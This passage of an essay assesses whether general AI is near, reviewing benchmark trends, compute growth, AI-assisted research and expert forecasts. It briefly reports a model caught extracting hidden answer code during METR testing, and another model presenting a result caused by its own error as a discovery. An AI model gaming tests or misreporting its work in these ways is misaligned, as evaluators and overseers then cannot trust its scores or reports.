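Even if their theorem fails, van Rooij and colleagues are therefore right that people often take the theoretical possibility of AGI as evidence that it will arrive soon. They quote Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who said in 1957 that there were already machines that think, learn and create. He expected them to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". The argument from the brain was just as good in 1957 as it is now, so no one can use it to work out whether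 AGI is five years away or seventy.

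## The argument that general AI can be reached soon

People who think AGI is close usually start from measurements. They point to charts of what AI systems can do, which have risen steeply, and extend the lines. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Measured ability has risen fast across many kinds of task.
2. The inputs behind the rise, mainly computing power and research, will keep growing.
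3. The same methods will close the gaps that remain.
4. So general AI is a few years away at most.

The argument is easiest to test if AGI is defined modestly as a machine that matches the median skilled adult at most of the work people can do on a computer. Definitions that require a robot, or a machine that matches the best human in every field, depend on extrapolating the trends further.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because none of the charts shows what level would count as general AI. Progress could be very fast and still have a long way to go. So it matters what each chart measures, and how close a system at the top of it would be to doing any human intellectual task.

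### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games that GPT-6 Astra played, the player sees a coloured grid and a few possible actions, and has to try the actions to learn what they do and what counts as winning. Later levels build on earlier ones. The score rewards using few moves, so choosing actions at random earns almost nothing, and little in books would help.

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, but frontier models scored under 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% in September. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

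Both of those scores came from a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest widely available model, scored 79% on the standard harness, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, according to MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools. MindStudio thinks this is fair if the products people use do the same, but objects that OpenAI's launch chart compared the result with those of older models tested under harder conditions.

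So about 30 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 100 points depend on the software around the model. The other 70 are still a very large gain in eight months. ARC Prize described the result as a step change in interactive reasoning in particular. That limit seems about right, because a player can find everything needed to win inside the game, while few jobs can be done using only what is in front of the worker.

### Freelance projects

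The Remote Labor Index is much closer to paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. People then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a client would find it at least as good. The score is the share of projects that pass.

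The best agent of October 2025 passed 2.5% of projects. More than four-fifths of the failures were incomplete, unusable or below a professional standard. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Out of 240 projects, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would be from 6 projects passed to about 99.

Mowshowitz singles out this result as large and important, but notes that Fable 5.2 barely improves on Opus 5.5 on some other benchmarks. The result is probably the best evidence for the argument, because no computer can check an architect's drawings or decide whether an animation looks good. But Fable 5.2 failed nearly three in five projects. The projects also leave out much ordinary work, since each came with a written brief and ended when the freelancer handed over the files.

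### Time horizons

The chart people most often extrapolate is from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes how optimists have used it to claim that AGI is close, while others have used it to warn of catastrophe. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

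The chart shows time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group works it out:

1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can check.
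2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed.
3. It gives an AI agent six attempts at each task.
4. It fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises.
5. It reads off the human time at which the chance is 50%, or 80%.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also differ between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

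METR (2026) reported in January that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The growth has since sped up. Faisal (2026) writes that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, citing The Information's report on METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

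Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. If that continued, a horizon of one 40-hour week would become ten weeks after one year and 100 weeks, or about two working years, after the next. A machine that could do two-year projects would be hard to distinguish from a capable employee, at least in software, which is why so many people find the chart persuasive.

The line is less reliable than it looks, especially at the top. In January METR had measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the figure literally. By May METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably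 measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November update added longer tasks.

Models also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, along with other forms of cheating. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

A subtler problem is that multiplying the human time by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes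 the early part of the trend line less impressive. But it doesn't explain away the growth since GPT-5, all of which happened above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily with each multiple of human time.

The larger limit is that time horizons depend on the subject matter. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. It says a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do every intellectual task a person can do in two hours.

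### When half the time isn't enough

Few employers would keep someone who failed half their assignments, and the horizon shrinks a lot when the required success rate rises. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Huxiu's figures for GPT-6 Astra show a steeper drop, from 12 hours to 70 minutes. The 12-hour figure doesn't match the working week in Faisal's account, perhaps because METR had added longer tasks by then.

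METR (2026) uses a formula that links the horizons at different success rates:

horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A small β means a gentle slope, so that the model sometimes manages very long tasks and sometimes fails at short ones. Huxiu's two figures imply a β of about 0.6, and the formula then gives the rest of the curve:

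| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

The values in the bottom rows are inferred from the curve, and nobody has measured them. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and that a few broken tasks would distort the result. Still, the table shows how the same model can seem astonishing to a researcher who needs one success in several attempts and useless to an office that needs the work to be right every time.

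METR also says that the trends at 50% and 80% success rates are very similar, which would mean that the length of tasks models can do at 80% is growing as fast as the length they can do at 50%, but lags behind it. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, it would take about a year for a model to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that Astra completes 50% of the time. Reaching 99% on those tasks would take a little over three years, if the curve kept its shape.

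### Open problems in mathematics

An unsolved problem is an unusually clean test because its solution isn't in any model's training data. Checking the solution by computer also rules out arguments that are persuasive but wrong.

In 2026 AI passed this test repeatedly. In November it was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its Claude model that settled the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every well-behaved linear operation on a certain infinite-dimensional space must leave some smaller part of the space in place. Claude found an operation that doesn't.

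In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder tried to measure the overall surge in solved math problems by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so AI isn't succeeding merely because computers are good at searching for counterexamples.

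These proofs show that language models can do more than repeat what people have written. They are also far beyond what a median skilled adult, or nearly any adult, could do. But mathematicians had spent decades deciding that these problems were worth solving and stating them exactly, so the AI systems were given a fully specified task and their answers could be checked conclusively.

Measured ability has risen fast, and across more kinds of task than sceptics expected, but it has risen unevenly. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports results from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. Astra came top overall with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

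### Whether computing power will keep growing

Developers use compute to train larger networks, to let a model practise on more problems and to run more agents for longer. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

Compute growth therefore slowed a great deal while the growth of METR's time horizons sped up. New chips alone can't explain the recent progress, so much of it must have come from better training methods and better use of existing chips. In November Epoch AI put the growth in capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, and expected that pace to slow too.

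The premise looks safe for a year or two, because companies order chips and start building data centres well in advance. It is harder to defend over longer periods. Four more years of 2.5-fold annual growth would mean selling 39 times as much computing power each quarter as today, which would require enough factories, electricity and customers. If growth in compute falls much further, the argument will depend on the other input, research.

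### AI that speeds up AI research

AI could do some of the research itself. AI agents already write code, run experiments and look for faults in training runs. If they find ways to build more capable models with the same chips, those models will be better researchers and may find further improvements sooner. If this feedback is strong enough, progress could speed up even if compute stopped growing.

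The catch is that a project moves at the speed of its slowest parts. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a researcher spends 60% of their time coding and AI makes coding ten times faster. Their research then goes only 2.2 times faster, and even instant coding would make it only 2.5 times faster. To make research ten times faster, AI has to take over at least 90% of it, including choosing the experiments and interpreting them. Experiments also need chips, and AI agents can't shorten a month-long training run to a day just by being clever.

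METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives an early measurement of how much a better model helps with research. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task, and success on that task is easy to measure by timing the script, so the result probably overstates how much AI helps with research in general.

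METR found in a separate study of Anthropic that AI might be doubling the company's pace of progress, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At double the pace, six years of work would take three. But METR published the study with heavy redactions. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence, so outsiders cannot judge the figure.

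Full automation would be a much bigger change than doubling. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR thought Mythos was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain about this. Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version.

### AI at work in a research office

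The most doubtful part of the argument is the claim that the same methods will close the remaining gaps. Epoch AI looked for those gaps by giving models its own employees' work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. Graders score each task against a list of the requirements they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

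Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October 2026. They stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The score also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way there, since the models may have met the easier requirements first.

Astra and Fable 5.1 both made mistakes on tasks that were not technically difficult. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported this as an important discovery about the models' abilities, without checking whether its own error had caused the surprising result. Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch's graphics but missed what they had in common, and it produced a cluttered chart where a human designer drew a simple one.

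*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two of the Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so the index evidently doesn't measure something that matters in office work.

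On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference could seriously hinder self-improvement, because a system has trouble learning from better work it can't recognise.

### Checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they think that people and organisations, which change slowly, will set the pace of AI's effects.

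The way models are trained explains this gap. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works very well when the scoring program is easy to run and accurate, as it is for a proof or a piece of code with tests. Nobody has such a program for judging whether a research question is good. It may take years to find out, and if developers use a rough substitute, the model may learn to score well on it without asking better questions.

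METR's November update, which Newsroom America summarises, included open-ended tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. OpenAI reported that its models also do worse on the real tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the results didn't surprise him.

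### Reliability, memory and physical work

Naam compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with the predictions of benchmark trends. Extending METR's results with Epoch's index gives the best models of 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one at Google (about 9 minutes). He also finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

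The size of this gap is debatable. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and one objection, which Naam tries to answer, is that the companies' records include impossible tasks that a person would also have failed. But its direction fits METR's own findings that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

The hardest gap to close may be continual learning, the ability to acquire lasting knowledge or skill during use. GPT-6 Astra still had this gap, and current training methods aren't well suited to closing it. Reinforcement learning uses thousands of attempts, while a new employee learns an office's habits from being corrected once or twice. Retraining a network on each day's events is possible but tends to damage what the network learned earlier, a problem researchers have studied since the 1980s.

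The usual workaround, giving agents notes to read, may be enough. People rely on written records too, and nobody has shown that a machine has to update its weights to do a job well.

Physical tasks count only under some definitions of AGI, but progress on them has been better for the optimists than one might expect. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 can control robots well enough to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, including on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most systems built for controlling robots. Robots are still a long way from cleaning an unfamiliar house or mending a roof. Training them is also slower than training software, except in simulations that leave out much of what makes the real world difficult.

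### Earlier gaps closed quickly

Optimists reply that critics have made lists like this before, and that models keep learning to do the things listed. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. Hong and colleagues had to remove a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests of AI a year ago and now rates Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America.

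Some gaps in AI's abilities have closed quickly, which is a good reason not to call any particular gap permanent. It's a weaker reason to expect all of them to close soon, because most of the gaps that closed fastest had a benchmark that developers could train against. Some gaps haven't narrowed, such as long-term memory storage, which stayed at zero in the Hendrycks score from GPT-4 to GPT-5. As progress continues, the remaining gaps will tend to be the ones that current methods handle badly.

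The Remote Labor Index fits that explanation less well, because people judge the projects and the best score still rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Fable 5.2 scored 82% at Epoch, up from 65% for Fable 5.1 a month earlier, which is also a sign of progress if the two rounds are comparable. This evidence suggests that AI is improving at open-ended work too, from a lower starting point, which makes it harder to defend the claim that the "chasm" is growing than the claim that it exists.

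### How to tell a lasting gap from a temporary one

Researchers could get the most direct evidence by taking a standard that models have reached on checkable tasks, such as doing a week's work as well as a professional, and recording how much later models reach it on open-ended tasks that only people can judge. A steady delay of a year or so would mean that models are improving at open-ended tasks as fast as at checkable ones. If the delay grew with each generation of models, the methods would be reaching their limits. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on open-ended tasks to remain hard to establish, partly because each measurement needs experts' time and experts disagree.

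Reliability is easier to track. If the 80% horizon on companies' real work starts to double every few months, as the 50% horizon on METR's tasks does, the gap that Naam describes is only a delay. A fair test of memory would put an agent and a new human employee in the same office for a month and compare how much each improved from the first week to the fourth. An agent that improved as much as the person, without engineers rewriting its notes, would remove one of the main objections to calling it general.

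The first score on each new kind of test may be the most revealing result, because a system with general ability should do reasonably well on an unfamiliar test when it comes out, as people do. So far, frontier models have started near zero on each new version of ARC-AGI and on the Remote Labor Index, then improved within months. That is fast progress, but the engineers who build the next model are still doing some of the adapting.

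## What forecasters expected and how they did

None of the trend lines gives a date for AGI, so researchers also ask people to predict one. Their answers range from next year to the next century. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but a surprising amount comes from how the question is worded and who is asked.

### How a survey produces a date

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and her colleagues run the best-known surveys, which go to people who have published at leading AI conferences. They ask about two milestones instead of "AGI". The first is when machines, with no human help, could do any task to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost. The second is when machines could take over every occupation, also doing the work better and more cheaply than people.

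In 2016, 352 researchers replied, about a fifth of those contacted, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The later figures are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Each date is the year by which the pooled answers give a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

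An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the forecast date for machines doing every occupation shouldn't be later than the date for every task. In 2023 it was 69 years later. "Task" probably makes people think of something small, such as booking an appointment, while "occupation" makes them think of a receptionist's whole job, including responding when a patient collapses.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half of the participants how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the first milestone. It asked the other half for the probability of the milestone in 10, 20 and 40 years. Both versions should produce the same curve, but the second tends to produce later dates.

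The researchers then have to turn more than 1,700 answers into one date. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three numbers and average the curves:

F(*t*) = (F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + F_N(*t*)) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of people and F₁(*t*) is the first person's probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years. The published date is when F reaches 50%. Suppose one person's 50% date is 10 years away and another's is 100. With the simplest curve of the type AI Impacts uses, the pooled date is 26 years away, while the midpoint is 55. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and averaging them both require judgement.

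The choice of respondents can matter just as much. A survey from 2012 and 2013 by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom gave a median of 2040 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI researchers. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the AGI groups also gave the earliest dates, which is unsurprising because people who think AGI is a century away seldom attend conferences about it.

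### Simon, Minsky and the students in London

Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. Both were badly wrong. In 1985 the most successful commercial AI followed handwritten rules about a single subject, and a generation after Minsky's prediction the most famous AI was Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

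Most of the field did not expect AGI soon, although people often cite Simon's and Minsky's predictions as evidence that it always has. Those two predictions are famous partly because they were so confident. In 1972 Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* reports that most expected human-level machine intelligence to take 50 years or more. That meant 2022 at the earliest, so nobody can call their forecast wrong yet.

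Their failure doesn't show that AGI is still far away unless whatever prevented it in 1985 still does. Simon underestimated how much harder it would be for machines to recognise a face or understand a children's story than to prove theorems. In 1956 he and his colleagues had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 theorems from a standard work on logic. Proving theorems seemed to be the height of human intellect, so it was natural to suppose that other abilities would follow.

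Like Simon, today's optimists can cite theorems, and they too must assume that success on well-defined problems will extend to everything else. They have a stronger case than he did because current models already do much of that other work, including two in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The old failures are a reason to examine the assumption carefully rather than dismiss the people who make it.

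Those failures may also have made researchers too cautious. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) says in a report on the future of AI research that over-promising led to several "winters" and that the field learned to avoid speculating about the future.

### The AAAI survey

For the same report, AAAI surveyed its community and got 475 responses. About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. More than half were in North America.

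In the most quoted result, about 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, uses the figure to argue that policymakers shouldn't plan around AGI.

The headline overstates the survey result. The question was about a method, not a date, so a researcher who expected somebody to find a better method next year would also have answered "unlikely". The meaning of the result also depends on whether "current approach" meant neural networks in general or only larger networks trained on more text. The companies still use neural networks, but they have since gone well beyond training larger ones on more text, with much more reinforcement learning and with agents that work for days.

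The 76% may also represent fewer people than it seems to. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and 55% chose reasoning while 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. If 31% to 55% chose AGI, about 150 to 260 people answered.

Another of the survey's results has already held up poorly. Nearly 62% of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, applying explicit rules as the Logic Theorist did. In 2026 language models found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades, while symbolic software mostly checked those proofs.

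Salvaggio also reports that 77% of respondents would put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI". People could hold this priority because they think AGI is a fantasy or because they think it is close and dangerous. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports that 70% opposed halting AGI research.

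### Estimates from 2026

The most careful recent estimate comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May 2026.

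Under LEAP's demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters gave the same probability and a median date of 2047.

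People tend to quote the 2050 date without its condition. Multiplying the two numbers puts the experts' estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%, and it wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

The panel was predicting whether more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could happen years after AGI is built. The organisers themselves once confused a forecast of panelists' opinions with a forecast of AI progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, they reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, then corrected it. The 23% was the share of panelists that the average expert expected to say rapid progress best described the state of AI.

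The AI Futures Project expects much earlier dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, which the project's members then considered the single most likely year, though their median dates were later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

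METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. This means that a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI would at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is AGI by almost anyone's definition.

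In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely agreed with METR's findings but thought this went too far. METR measured the speed of AI research, but the AI Futures Project's forecast also requires an AI that is superhuman at AI research to become superhuman at everything else soon afterwards. Sceptics doubt that second step because collecting data in other fields could take a long time.

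Others changed their minds in the same month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but lists many sceptics too.

The laboratory leaders' forecasts are closer to the AI Futures Project's than to LEAP's. By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that the leading laboratories are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. He was writing in support of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by AI company employees.

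| Forecaster | What has to exist | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, with most of the panel agreeing | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if it happens |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% by the end of 2027 |
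| Demis Hassabis, 2026 | Human-level AGI | Possible within five years |
| Sam Altman, August 2026 | An internal system he would call AGI | By the end of 2026 |

These people know far more about their own systems than any panel does, but they are also raising money. Only the first three rows include a probability or a definition that others could check.

### Todd's scorecard

Forecasts of AGI can't be scored until it arrives or the predicted dates pass, but forecasts of smaller advances can. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of these forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and not by much.

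| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
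| Large effects on employment and GDP | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

Todd predicted higher scores than most forecasters on both tests, but his predictions were still far too low. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. An earlier set of forecasts was also too low. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was out of date by the end of 2024.

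LEAP's spring survey had a similar problem before it had even closed. Asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, the experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey ended, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. (Huxiu's figure for GPT-6 Astra, 70 minutes, is much lower, so the two may not come from the same set of tasks.)

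Todd attributes his own misses partly to expecting low scores to keep rising by the same number of points, when they often double. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, four more two-point gains bring it to 12%, but four more doublings bring it to 64%. He also didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Forecasters were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI solved one of the seven in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

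A question's wording can complicate judging its forecasts. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, which could prove right for the publication date even if they were wrong about when AI would solve the problem.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and a different selection can give a different result. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, listed five well-known predictions as settled by September, and four had failed. Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within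 five years. Five hand-picked predictions prove very little, but in Hinton's case AI did become very good at reading scans, and hospitals still need radiologists because they also do a lot of other work.

### From benchmark forecasts to dates for AGI

If everyone has been underestimating AI, it seems AGI will come sooner than they think. AI scores on FrontierMath got close to the maximum in about a quarter of the time Todd expected. If LEAP's 24 years to 2050 shrank by the same factor, AGI would arrive in 2032.

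But forecasters' accuracy in Todd's scorecard varied by topic. They were far off on tests with checkable answers, somewhat low on revenue and the use of AI at work, and right that employment and GDP would barely change. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, so it has more in common with the questions about work than with FrontierMath. The size of the error on mathematics doesn't necessarily mean that AGI forecasts need the same correction.

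The panelists seem to judge AI's long-term impact separately from its recent progress. LEAP asked them in summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. AI beat many forecasts between the two surveys, but the experts' average rating rose only from 7.86 to 8.06.

Forecasters may have moved their AGI dates too little. A machine that can do every intellectual task can also do research mathematics, so anyone who expected AI to take until 2054 to solve a great open problem couldn't consistently expect AGI before then. That reason for a late date no longer holds, and anyone who still favours 2050 needs another, such as slow progress on memory or on work that only people can judge.

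The mathematics results also showed that experts are poor judges of which tasks are hard for machines, so they may be underestimating the difficulty of some tasks. Simon thought the hard part was proving theorems. Running the front desk of a doctor's surgery may turn out to be harder for a machine than solving a Millennium Prize problem, and no forecaster has a good record on such questions.

If Todd is right, company leaders' forecasts need a smaller correction. His rule of thumb is that what they predict will happen in six months takes six to 18 months, up to three times as long. Applying that rule to Hassabis's five-year forecast gives a date between 2031 and 2041. But the rule comes from short-term forecasts about products and test scores, and nobody has yet been able to check it on a forecast about AGI.

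## The claims that general AI has already been reached

General AI can't be a near-term research goal if it already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023, when GPT-4 was new, that it did, and Agüera y Arcas still defends that view.

He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a system a much wider range of abilities. Users can therefore ask a language model to do an open-ended range of things, and it can use other software for tasks it does poorly.

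In humans, language and reasoning can be separated. People who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still do maths, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no clean separation between the two. He may be right, but he doesn't specify how competent a system must be to count as general. If "general" only means "not limited in advance to certain subjects", a system that answers questions about everything, often wrongly, is general. GPT-4 was general in that sense, but Hendrycks and colleagues later scored it at 27% on their measure of general AI.

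### The argument in *Nature*

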